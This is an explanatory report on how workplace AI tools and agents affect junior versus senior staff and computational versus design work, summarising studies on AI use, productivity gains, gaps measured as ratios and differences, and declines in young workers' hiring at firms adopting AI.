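# Unequal effects of workplace AI by seniority and discipline, and what leaders can do about them

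## What the gaps are and how AI can widen or narrow them

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools that produce text, code and images have spread through office work since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but they do not help everyone equally. In one team, a newcomer gets far more done with AI while an experienced colleague gains almost nothing; in another, the experienced colleague extends their lead. Programmers and designers also differ in how much of their work the tools can do and in what happens to their jobs afterwards. A "gap" can mean a difference in who uses AI, how much each person produces, who has a job or who gets promoted. AI can narrow one of these gaps while widening another.

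### Who counts as junior, and what counts as design

Junior staff are people in entry-level posts who still work under close review. Senior staff direct or review other people's work. Many employees belong to neither group, and a leader can learn little about them by comparing the two.

Seniority here depends on whether people review others' work or have their own reviewed, not on their age. A lawyer with twenty years' experience who joins a software company as a data scientist is junior in that work, whatever the salary, because every analysis will at first be checked. A design director who moves from cars to video games is senior because they review artists' work from the first day, even though the artists know more about games. AI may still help that director much as it helps a beginner, by filling in facts about an unfamiliar field.

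Payroll files and polls rarely show who reviews whom, so researchers measure seniority by age or job title instead. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) treat workers aged 22 to 25 as "early-career". Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* sorts employees into leaders, managers and individual contributors, who manage nobody. A 24-year-old who runs a team would be early-career in the first and a manager in the second.

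Computational disciplines, such as software engineering and data science, mainly produce code, data analysis or models. Design disciplines, such as product, graphic, game and architectural design, mainly produce the form or experience of something. Some jobs involve both. A design engineer who draws an app's screens and writes the code behind them belongs with design if reviewers mostly argue about layout and flow, and with computing if they mostly argue about whether the code is fast and safe. A game artist who writes short scripts to scatter trees across a landscape is still a designer, because the landscape is the product. If the same artist starts spending the week building such scripts for the whole studio, the job becomes computational because its main product is now code.

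### AI at work in late 2026

Many US employees use AI at work, but it takes up a small share of their working time. In August 2026, 16% used it daily, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's running poll, *Artificial Intelligence*. Daily use reached 44% in technology companies. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports survey estimates that generative AI took up 6.3% of all work hours in May 2026 and saved time equal to 2.2% of those hours. Employees use AI most often for writing, research and problem-solving, according to Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*. Frequent users say they now spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort, according to Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026).

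The larger change is that people are handing over longer tasks. An agent is a program built on an AI model that works through many steps towards a goal, opening files, running code and correcting its own errors, while a person gives the instruction and reviews the result. Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, compared how people produce a blog post in its chat products and in Claude Code, its tool for agents. The typical chat took 13 exchanges, while the typical Claude Code session contained one human prompt.

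Software developers have gone furthest. For JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a maker of programming tools asked more than 15,000 professional developers about the previous month's code. On average they said that agents wrote about 47% of it in full, that they wrote 38% with some AI assistance and that they wrote 27% by hand. (The shares exceed 100% because respondents picked from bands.)

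*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August. Even non-technical employees would need half their week to read everything their agents write. Waiting for a human reply accounts for 80% of the delays in agent sessions there, according to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anthropic is an extreme case because it builds and sells the tools, but it shows a workplace where the speed of work depends more on review than on production.

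### One job taken apart

A job consists of many tasks, and AI affects only some of them. A hypothetical junior data analyst at a retailer, for example, works 40 hours a week.

| Task | Hours | Could AI do it or speed it up? | What happens at this firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating customer records | 6 | Yes | The firm bars AI from customer data |
| Reading briefs and old reports | 6 | Yes | The firm provides a tool; the analyst prefers to read |
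| Writing and running data queries | 16 | Yes | An agent does it from a short instruction |
| Writing up the findings | 6 | Yes | The analyst writes; AI suggests cuts and rewording |
| Agreeing with the sales manager what to ask | 6 | Hardly | The analyst does it alone |

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. Four of the analyst's five tasks qualify, so exposure is 80% by number of tasks, or 85% by hours. Adoption is the organisation's deployment of AI, which here doesn't extend to the customer records. Use is what the individual does with the tools. The analyst uses them only for the queries and the write-up, which take 22 of the 40 hours. A researcher who knows only the job title would call this analyst highly exposed and would miss that AI plays no part in almost half the week.

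The queries are an example of automation, in which AI does a task in place of a person. The write-up is an example of augmentation, in which AI helps a person who still does the task. The two are harder to separate in data than in a table. Anthropic counts a conversation as automated when the user gives an order, but also when the user only sends the result back for changes, as in "make it more casual". Automation also tends to create a new task, because somebody has to check the queries. If the junior cannot judge them, a senior has to do it.

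Researchers measure exposure to AI in different ways. Theoretical exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could do. Observed exposure, as Anthropic calculates it, is the share that people already do with Claude. Reported exposure is workers' own estimate of how much of their job AI could do alone today. Workers' estimates are higher than observed exposure but lower than theoretical exposure.

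Seniority also matters. In an Anthropic survey of about 9,700 Claude users, people with at least 15 years' experience estimated the share of their tasks that AI could do at about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year did. The experienced users cited the judgement, knowledge of context and handling of people that their work requires. The analyst's manager, who mostly does the kind of work in the table's last row, would probably say the same.

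A senior who saves time by giving a task to AI may be removing a junior's work. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) asked 1,106 employed US adults in July about ten common work tasks. Twenty per cent said that AI now handles at least one task that they or their team once passed to a coworker or contractor, most commonly data analysis. The question covered coworkers of every rank, but routine analysis is the sort of task that seniors hand to juniors.

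### Four outcomes that can part company

Use means who works with AI, how often and on what, and it is the first thing a leader might compare between groups. Output is the work a person completes on a task in a given time, at a given quality. Employment is whether a job exists and somebody holds it, which for a group is measured by headcount and hiring. Career progress is movement in responsibility, grade and pay over time, measured mainly by promotion and time to promotion.

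Using AI more does not always raise a firm's output. In a study that Imas summarises in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, Fiona Chen and James Stratton followed 100,000 engineers at 500 firms that bought AI coding assistants at different times. They used difference-in-differences, which compares one group's change over time with another's over the same period. Engineers finished tasks 8.7% faster, but overall the firms' output did not rise and their employment did not change. Output did rise at firms whose product is software, whereas a retailer that maintains a website, for example, had no use for more software.

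Output can rise while employment falls. Wilmers and colleagues found that as agents spread through Anthropic, employees produced more code per person and junior posts made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. Interviewees at the 58 companies in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and the Stanford lab cites research in which firms employed fewer juniors after adopting AI. When companies reduce hiring, the people affected are outside the organisation, so surveys of current staff will miss them.

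Averages across all ages can hide larger gaps among young workers. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's payroll data, employment has grown by 1.1% a year since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 2.0% in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% in the least exposed. For this age group, employment did worse in occupations where people mostly use AI for automation, while augmentation showed no clear relation to employment. These are correlations, and economists disagree about how much of the fall AI caused.

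Career progress can lag behind output. Suppose a junior graphic designer makes six layouts a week with AI instead of three. The promotion committee is unsure how much of the work is the designer's own, so it waits another year. Meanwhile, the designer has had less practice at the decisions a senior must make. Promotion also depends on who will vouch for a person, and therefore on their professional network, which is the colleagues, mentors and outside contacts who give them help, information, recommendations and work. A network buffers an effect of AI when that effect is less harmful for people with stronger networks than for otherwise similar people with weaker ones.

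Workers seem to see both benefits and risks in AI. In Anthropic's survey, 86% of respondents said AI made them faster and 57% said it made their skills more valuable, but more than a third thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60% chance of losing their job within a year. The respondents were regular Claude users, who are disproportionately programmers and managers.

### Relative and absolute gaps

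Even for a single outcome, a gap can narrow as a ratio while widening as a difference. Suppose a junior produces 10 units of work a month and a senior 20, and AI adds 25% to the junior's output and 15% to the senior's. The junior now produces 12.5 units and the senior 23, so the senior's output falls from 2 times the junior's to 1.84 times, but the difference between them grows from 10 units to 10.5.

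| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | 10 | 12.5 |
| Senior | 20 | 23 |
| Relative gap (senior ÷ junior) | 2.0 | 1.84 |
| Absolute gap (senior − junior) | 10 | 10.5 |

The relative gap, which is the ratio between the two groups' results, has narrowed. The absolute gap, which is the difference between them, has widened because the senior gained 3 units (15% of 20) and the junior gained only 2.5 (25% of 10). The ratio falls whenever the junior's percentage gain is larger than the senior's. The difference falls only when the junior's percentage gain exceeds the senior's multiplied by the starting ratio, which here is 15% × 2.0 = 30%. Any junior gain between 15% and 30% therefore narrows the relative gap but widens the absolute gap.

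Gallup found that the gap in frequent AI use between managers and individual contributors narrowed as a ratio but widened in percentage points. In 2023, 15% of managers and 9% of individual contributors used AI frequently. By the second quarter of 2026, the shares were 36% and 26%, so the ratio had fallen from 1.7 to 1.4 while the difference had grown from 6 points to 10. Over the same period, frequent use among leaders rose from 17% to 51%. The ratio of their share to that of individual contributors barely changed, from 1.9 to 2.0, but the difference roughly tripled, from 8 points to 25. A company could accurately describe either gap as stable or alarming, depending on which measure it used.

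The measure a leader needs depends on the decision. For pay by results, the leader needs the absolute gap. At 100 dollars a unit, the senior's lead over the junior grows from 1,000 to 1,050 dollars a month. The ratio is more useful for setting salary bands. A senior on twice the junior's salary used to produce twice as much and now produces 1.84 times as much, which gives the junior an argument for a rise. However, a senior's salary also pays for review and judgement, which a count of units misses.

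Promotion depends on how far the junior is from the required level, so it matters whether the firm raises that level. If the firm promotes people who reach the old senior level of 20 units, the junior's shortfall drops from 10 units to 7.5. If the requirement rises with the seniors' output to 23, the shortfall grows to 10.5, despite the junior's larger percentage gain.

Staffing decisions depend on how much juniors produce relative to seniors and how much work the firm can sell. Matching one senior's output took 2.0 juniors before AI and now takes 1.84, so with salaries unchanged, a junior has become the cheaper way to buy a unit of work. Four juniors and two seniors used to produce 80 units and now produce 96 with AI. If customers still want only 80, a junior could lose their job even though juniors' output rose fastest. The firm can produce 83.5 units with one fewer junior, but only 73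 with one fewer senior.

### Why the same tool can push either way

The gains of 25% for juniors and 15% for seniors apply only to work done with the tool, so a tool that helps juniors more on each task can still widen the gap if seniors use it for more of their work. If juniors use it for a fifth of their work and seniors for half, the juniors' overall gain falls to 5% and the seniors' to 7.5%. Their outputs are then 10.5 and 21.5 units, so the difference grows from 10 to 11 units and the ratio from 2.0 to 2.05.

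Imas offers this as an explanation for a puzzle in the research. In controlled studies, where researchers give everyone the same tool and a well-defined task, AI tends to help the less experienced most. Outside those studies, people who already have an advantage tend to use AI more. Jones found in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (2026) that employees who use AI are more likely to hold good jobs to begin with, so simply comparing users with non-users attributes their earlier advantages to AI. JetBrains reports that about a quarter of senior developers let agents write more than 80% of their code. The share is smaller among juniors, who tend to work alongside the AI. Imas calls the explanation a conjecture, and unequal use cannot fully explain the puzzle, because some studies find larger gains for experienced staff even when researchers assign the tool.

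## Who produces more with AI, junior or senior staff

Seniors who produce more than juniors without AI usually still do when both have it, so most of the research compares how much each group gains. Experiments with the assistants of 2022 to 2024 mostly found larger gains among newcomers and weaker performers. Two large studies found the reverse, and the 2026 studies of agents have found both patterns. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on coding assistants, covers six papers that consider developers' experience. In five, juniors appear to benefit more, and in the sixth, only experienced developers benefit.

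### Larger gains for newcomers and weaker performers

In the best-known study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond examined about 5,000 customer support staff at a large software firm that introduced an assistant built on a GPT language model. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that problems resolved per hour rose by 14–15% on average and by 34% among novices. The most experienced staff gained very little, according to Brookings. *Who the Agent Rewards* says the three economists propose that the model had learned the best staff's methods and made them available to everyone else. Newcomers would then get methods that normally take months to learn, while top performers would mostly see answers they already knew.

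The software firm did not decide at random who got the assistant first. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) avoids that weakness by analysing three trials that randomised developers' access to GitHub Copilot. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran the trials in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot only completed code as a developer typed. Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for review), but the data are noisy and the true figure could plausibly lie between 6% and 46%.

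Only Microsoft supplied hire dates and job levels, so the comparison by experience rests on one company. *Academic Research on AI-Assisted Programming Productivity* reports that output, measured in pull requests, rose by 27–39% among recent hires and by 8–13% among longer-serving developers. By job level, juniors gained 21–40% and seniors 7–16%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the juniors' percentage gain is about 2.7 times the seniors', so the absolute gap would also narrow unless seniors started with more than 2.7 times the juniors' output. However, pull requests are a poor measure of senior work because the most senior people at these companies code less.

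An experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba shows that AI can also make good performers worse. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed 5,940 customer-service staff in early 2024. Alibaba randomly gave about half of them an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. All the staff had been in the job for less than a year, so the experiment compares stronger and weaker newcomers, not juniors and seniors.

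The researchers sorted staff into fifths by their earlier customer ratings. Access to the assistant raised the bottom fifth's ratings by 0.81 points on a five-point scale and lowered the top fifth's by 0.28. Among staff who had the assistant, the gap between the two groups fell from 1.82 points to 0.87. The weaker staff had become more pleasant to deal with but no better at solving problems, since just as many of their customers came back with the same issue within three days. Slightly more of the top fifth's customers came back.

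Ni and colleagues attribute the decline among top performers to disrupted routines. Staff at Alibaba handle several chats at once. When top performers used the assistant, they spent about 27% more time away from each customer, mostly starting or diagnosing other chats, and took 9% longer to reply. The evidence for the extra time away is statistically weak, but the delays occurred in the later stages of the chats, where the assistant offered no help.

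Companies tend to hire people with similar backgrounds, so studies inside firms may not show how much AI can help a more varied group. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, therefore ran an experiment outside any firm. They asked 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 to solve a business problem, some with an AI assistant and some without. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread). Both groups did better with AI, and the gap between them shrank by three-quarters, to 0.139. An education gap remained in a follow-up exercise without AI, which suggests that the assistant had raised the less educated group's output more than its skill.

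### Larger gains for the experienced

The main evidence on the other side comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) analysed more than 30 million contributions by 160,097 developers. GitHub doesn't record whether a person or a machine wrote a piece of code, so the researchers trained a program to tell the difference, using functions (small self-contained blocks of code) written by people and AI-written versions of the same functions. They then compared each developer's output in quarters with more AI use and quarters with less.

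Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* estimates that AI wrote 29% of new functions in the United States by the end of 2024 and raised developers' output by 3.6%. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, but only the experienced programmers produced measurably more. They also moved more readily into new areas of software.

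The study has a large sample, but it is not an experiment. A developer might start a new project and use more AI in the same quarter, and the extra code from the project would then look like an effect of AI. Daniotti and colleagues acknowledged in the 2025 version of their paper that their method was not ideal for establishing cause. In that version, they measured experience by years of activity on GitHub, so a veteran programmer with a new account would count as a beginner. They could see only public Python code, whereas most juniors in companies work on private code.

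In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues assigned the AI at random, which avoids the first of these problems. They recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya, whose businesses included farms, restaurants and clothing shops. Half got a GPT-4-based adviser over WhatsApp and half got ordinary business guides, according to Columbia Business School. Over about two and a half months, the adviser had no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. But it made businesses that had been doing badly perform nearly 10% worse, while those that had been doing well performed over 15% better. The difference in effect between the weak and strong businesses is more certain than the gain among the strong ones.

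Owners of struggling and successful businesses asked similar questions and received similar advice. Those with struggling businesses were more likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, which can lose money without fixing the underlying problem, while those with successful businesses tended to pick the suggestions that suited their circumstances. These owners were not junior or senior staff, but choosing between plausible options is a large part of a senior employee's job.

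### What studies of agents found in 2026

Most of these results come from studies of tools that offered suggestions and left the rest of the work to the person. Agents could help beginners by doing tasks that beginners cannot do themselves, or help experts by letting them direct more work at once.

The best field evidence comes from Microsoft. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, tracked tens of thousands of its engineers between January and April 2026. The engineers could use two agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, on top of the AI assistants they already had. Those who started in the first week went on to merge about 24% more pull requests than the researchers' model predicted they would have merged without the agents. (Merging a pull request means accepting it into the shared code.)

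Mid-level engineers merged about 21% more in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in their own weeks without one. Junior engineers and the more senior managers gained more than that, so gains were smallest in the middle. The same pattern appeared by length of service, although the newest hires may have merged more simply because they were settling into the job.

Juniors were also slower to start using Copilot CLI. Their odds of trying it in a given week were 13–14% lower than those of mid-level engineers, while the odds for engineers one level above the middle were about 22% higher. Lower use could offset some of the juniors' larger gain per user. Murphy-Hill and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, which sells such tools, treat the comparison of weeks as a correlation because engineers may use agents most in weeks when the work is easy.

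Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, grouped them by how active they were before adopting AI, and counted their commits, which are saved sets of code changes. The table shows the results 21 to 30 weeks after developers began using agents that work alongside them. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Developers by earlier activity | Commits a week before | Gain with agents | Extra commits a week |
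|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | 0.4 | 217% | 0.9 |
| Second quarter | 1.5 | 113% | 1.7 |
| Third quarter | 4.2 | 79% | 3.3 |
| Most active quarter | 20.7 | 62% | 12.8 |

The least active developers' commits rose most in percentage terms, so the ratio of the most active group's commits to theirs roughly halved, from about 52 to 26. But the most active developers added about fourteen times as many commits as the least active, so the gap between the groups grew from about 20 commits a week to 32.

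Activity is only a rough guide to seniority, because a senior engineer who spends the week reviewing code makes few commits. Much of the extra code also never reached users. The same agents raised commits by 109% overall but releases of finished software by only 20%.

In Anthropic's own data, experts seem to do better with AI than novices. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated how well the user understood the task, whatever their job title. An accountant who knew exactly which rules a script had to follow could count as an expert without knowing how to program. A session was a verified success if it met the user's goal and left hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices' sessions succeeded by this measure 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users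 of intermediate skill or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

These figures measure how often people succeed with an agent, not how much they gain from it. Experts would succeed more often than novices even without AI. A novice who could never have written the program alone and now succeeds 15% of the time has gained a great deal. Claude also judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, so users may have looked more expert because their sessions went well. The more useful finding for a company is that most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject helped almost as much as mastery.

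Experienced developers also seem more willing to accept code from AI agents. In a study of the coding tool Cursor, an extra 6.6 years of experience was associated with a 6% higher rate of accepting agents' code, according to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*. With autocomplete, less experienced developers were more willing to accept suggestions. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of output, because developers can accept code and later discard it.

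In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks, half of them with AI, as Fortune reported. The developers took 19% longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025. People still cite this result as proof that AI slows experts down, but by February 2026, METR (2026) believed that developers were getting a larger speed-up from AI than a year earlier. It could no longer measure the speed-up reliably, partly because many developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI.

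### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once, so any one difference could seem to explain their different results. The table lists the main differences among the studies that measured a change in output or performance.

| Study | Who gained more | How people came to use AI | Work | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Novices | Firm introduced it in stages | Support chats | Early GPT-based assistant |
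| Cui and colleagues | Recent hires and juniors | Random access | Company code | Autocomplete, 2022–23 |
| Ni and colleagues | Lower-rated newcomers | Random access | Support chats | Suggested diagnoses and solutions, 2024 |
| Cruces and colleagues | Less educated adults | Random access | A set business problem | AI assistant |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Experienced developers | Own choice | Public code | Tools up to the end of 2024 |
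| Otis and colleagues | Owners of stronger businesses | Random access | Running a business | GPT-4 adviser |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Juniors and senior managers | Own choice | Company code | Agents, 2026 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Less active developers, in percentage terms | Own choice | Public code | Autocomplete and agents, 2022–26 |

#### Assigned or chosen use

The results in the table don't support the explanation that studies disagree mainly because advantaged people choose to use AI more. If that were the main reason, experiments would favour beginners and studies of voluntary use would favour experienced staff. But the Kenyan business owners were given their AI adviser at random, and the stronger businesses still gained more. Microsoft's engineers chose whether to use AI, and juniors still did well. On GitHub, beginners used AI more than experienced developers did but got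 no measurable benefit.

At Alibaba, too, the bottom fifth used the assistant in 39% of chats and the top fifth in 18%. This explains only part of the difference in how the assistant affected the two groups. When the researchers estimated the effect of actual use instead of access, the assistant still helped the bottom group and harmed the top one.

Chosen use does make the GitHub result less certain as a statement about cause, but it cannot explain the result in Kenya.

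#### Known answers or open questions

The nature of the work helps explain the contrast between Kenya and the two support studies. Alibaba's staff follow rules on what they may offer a customer who wants a refund, so a newcomer can safely send a correct suggestion without knowing why it is correct. The owner of a clothing shop has no such rules to follow when deciding whether to cut prices.

However, an open-ended problem isn't enough on its own for AI to help stronger performers more. *Who the Agent Rewards* describes an experiment with 758 management consultants in which those who began below average improved by 43% with GPT-4, and those above average by 17%. Consulting problems rarely have one right answer, and neither do most business problems like the one Cruces and colleagues set. But participants in both experiments were finished once they handed in an answer, whereas the Kenyan owners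 had to act on theirs and live with the results. This may be why poor choices hurt the owners so much more.

This explanation doesn't help with software, where Cui and colleagues and Daniotti and colleagues reached opposite results on the same broad kind of work.

#### Who checks the output

Differences in the ability to tell good output from bad fit the Kenyan result closely, because the two groups received similar advice but differed in what they selected. The same differences could also reconcile the two software studies. In a company, a colleague, often a more senior one, reviews a junior's pull request before it becomes part of the product, so the junior can benefit from AI without spotting all its mistakes. A beginner working alone on a public project may have no reviewer. No study has tested this explanation directly, but it would also account for the large gains among Microsoft's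 juniors, whom some colleagues expected to struggle. One engineer there doubted that juniors, who "don't know what they don't know", could use agents as effectively as experienced developers.

If that is right, part of the juniors' gain depends on extra work by seniors. A junior who submits 30% more code also gives the reviewer about 30% more to read, and neither Cui and colleagues nor Murphy-Hill and colleagues subtract the reviewer's time. A team's output may therefore rise less than its members' measured individual output.

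The top performers' losses at Alibaba seem to have come from changing a way of working that was already good. Checking cannot account for them. Ni and colleagues tested whether the best staff were better at avoiding suggestions that had misread the customer's problem, and found little difference. The top fifth used suggestions 4.2 percentage points more often when the diagnosis was right than when it was wrong, compared with 3.4 points for the bottom fifth.

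#### Older assistants or newer agents

The evidence is mixed for a popular explanation of these disagreements, that assistants helped beginners catch up and agents now reward experts. The findings on acceptance and success support it, but the two studies that measured changes in output with agents mostly do not. At Microsoft, juniors gained more than mid-level engineers. Agents also cannot explain the GitHub result in *Science*, because its data end in 2024, before most developers had used an agent.

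Agents do seem to widen the absolute gap between the most and least active developers. Demirer and colleagues found that the least active developers had larger percentage gains than the most active, both with autocomplete in 2022 and with the later agents. With autocomplete, the gains were 85% and 21%, which from their starting points meant about 0.8 extra commits a week for the least active group and 5 for the most active. With agents, the least active group gained hardly any more, at 0.9 extra commits a week, while the most active gained 13. The two comparisons involved different developers, so the tools may not explain all of the change.

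Anthropic's data suggest how this could happen. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. One instruction from an expert led to an average of 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Someone who already has plenty of well-defined work to hand over can multiply their output, whereas a beginner often first has to work out what to ask for.

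#### What counts as experience

Some of the disagreement may disappear once researchers separate different kinds of experience. The studies sort people by time with an employer, job level, years on a website, education, past ratings and business success. AI may give a veteran programmer who has just joined Microsoft the knowledge they lack about the company's code and also help them do more with their programming skill, so the same person could gain both as a newcomer and as an expert.

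In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett et al. (2026) have registered an experiment that would separate some of these factors. They plan to measure each participant's coding knowledge, career experience, time spent coding at work, skill with AI, reasoning ability and working memory before giving them tasks. They hypothesize that the benefit of AI grows with each of the six.

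## Hiring, promotion and careers after firms adopt AI

AI often helps juniors more than seniors on a given task, but firms that adopt it have tended to employ relatively fewer juniors afterwards. Most of the change comes from firms hiring fewer juniors, while those who already had jobs have largely kept them. Economists still dispute how much of the change is due to AI. Few researchers have studied promotion, and so far they have found little sign that AI has made it faster or slower for most people.

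### The shortfall among the youngest workers

The best-known figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which analysed records from the US payroll company ADP. The records covered 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper divided occupations into fifths by their exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. In July 2025, the shortfall was 15%.

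Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the two fifths most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%, while total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

The shortfall arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and departures slowed at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Pay hardly changed, and starting salaries for young recruits showed no clear relation to exposure. However, the records cover only base salary, so they could omit cuts to bonuses or shares in well-paid exposed jobs.

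ADP's clients are not typical of the whole economy, and the gap is much smaller in national data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their figures for 2022 to 2024 with the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Among the youngest workers, employment growth in the most exposed fifth trailed the least exposed by 13 percentage points in the payroll data but by only 2 in the survey, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In professional, information and financial services, however, the gap was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration. Software companies and consultancies therefore have more reason than hospitals to use the payroll figures as a guide.

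### Rival explanations for the shortfall

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present the 19% as an effect of AI. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and several other changes affected young office workers around 2022. The table shows how far employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations trailed growth in the least exposed fifth, before and after the researchers adjusted for other differences between occupations. It uses data from firms with records back to 2018.

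| Adjustment | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Working from home | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 (not statistically significant) |

#### Declines that began before ChatGPT

Frank and co-authors found that AI-exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept this finding as a reason for caution, and their own data show a similar pattern for young workers. Early in the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose sharply relative to the least exposed, but that gain had disappeared by November 2022. Their relative employment in the most exposed occupations has fallen by about 30 percentage points since its mid-2020 peak, and roughly 13 of those points only reversed the earlier gain.

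The other 17 took the exposed occupations below their 2018–19 level. If the decline were only a correction after the pandemic boom, it should have stopped at that level, but it has continued for more than three years since. That makes a simple correction unlikely, but it doesn't show that AI is the cause, because any lasting change that hurt young office workers from about 2022 would look much the same.

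#### Interest rates

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates discourage firms from expanding and so reduce hiring, which could explain the young workers' gap without AI. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February 2026 note by the Stanford team, found that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but hardly exposed to AI. The gap also appeared both in occupations with low sensitivity to rates and in those with high sensitivity.

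The reply is limited by the available measure of sensitivity to interest rates, which does not separate young workers from older ones. The measure also reflects rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected software companies.

In the same note, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations within the same firm at the same time, which removes the effect of anything that hits a whole firm at once. In that comparison, the decline became significant only in 2024, and they conceded that the earlier fall came at least partly from other causes. The later timing fits an AI explanation better, because few firms could have handed much junior work to the tools of early 2023. But the within-firm estimates changed more than the raw ones when the researchers improved their data, and the August revision leads with the raw figure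 instead.

#### Education and remote work

The adjustment for education matters most because it halves the gap, from 18 points to 9. Which figure is better depends on why degrees are related to the decline. If the pandemic damaged students' learning, or graduates have struggled for some other reason unrelated to AI, 9 is the better estimate. If AI is good at exactly the knowledge that universities teach, adjusting for degrees removes part of AI's own effect, and 18 is better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't tell from the data which explanation is right, so they treat the two figures as a range.

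Remote work could hurt juniors because they are harder to train at a distance. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explains much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring, but it explains little of that link in the payroll data.

#### Evidence that points to AI

The pattern by type of use is harder to explain without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered automation, augmentation and overall use of Claude together. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automation. The gap was about 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for workers over 40. Interest rates don't obviously explain this pattern. The decline was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most, although those states may differ in other ways.

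Smaller surveys provide weaker evidence. According to TechInformed, a March 2026 Anthropic paper estimated that young workers' entry into jobs exposed to AI was 14% lower than in 2022, but the result was barely statistically significant. Some of the young people who didn't enter these jobs may have stayed in their old ones or gone back to university.

AI probably accounts for part of the shortfall since 2024 and for less of the earlier fall. Nobody has established how large that part is.

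### What happens inside firms that adopt AI

Data on AI exposure alone cannot show whether the firms that hire fewer juniors are the ones that use AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) looks at adoption directly. Its May 2026 revision uses the LinkedIn profiles of 65 million workers at about 281,000 US firms.

The study counted a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one vacancy for somebody to build generative AI into its own work. A search of almost 200 million job postings for terms such as "LLM" and "prompt engineering" found about 603,000, and a language model then read these and picked out roughly 132,000 such vacancies. This gave 10,433 adopters, fewer than 4% of the firms, with 16% of the employment. The method misses firms whose staff use AI but which did not recruit anyone specifically to install it. "Junior" here means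 the two lowest of seven job levels and "senior" means everything above them, so many of the seniors don't review anyone's work.

From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and at other firms. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment continued to grow faster at adopters, as it had since 2015, and this trend did not change around ChatGPT's release. The gap between junior and senior employment within the same firm also widened by about 9%.

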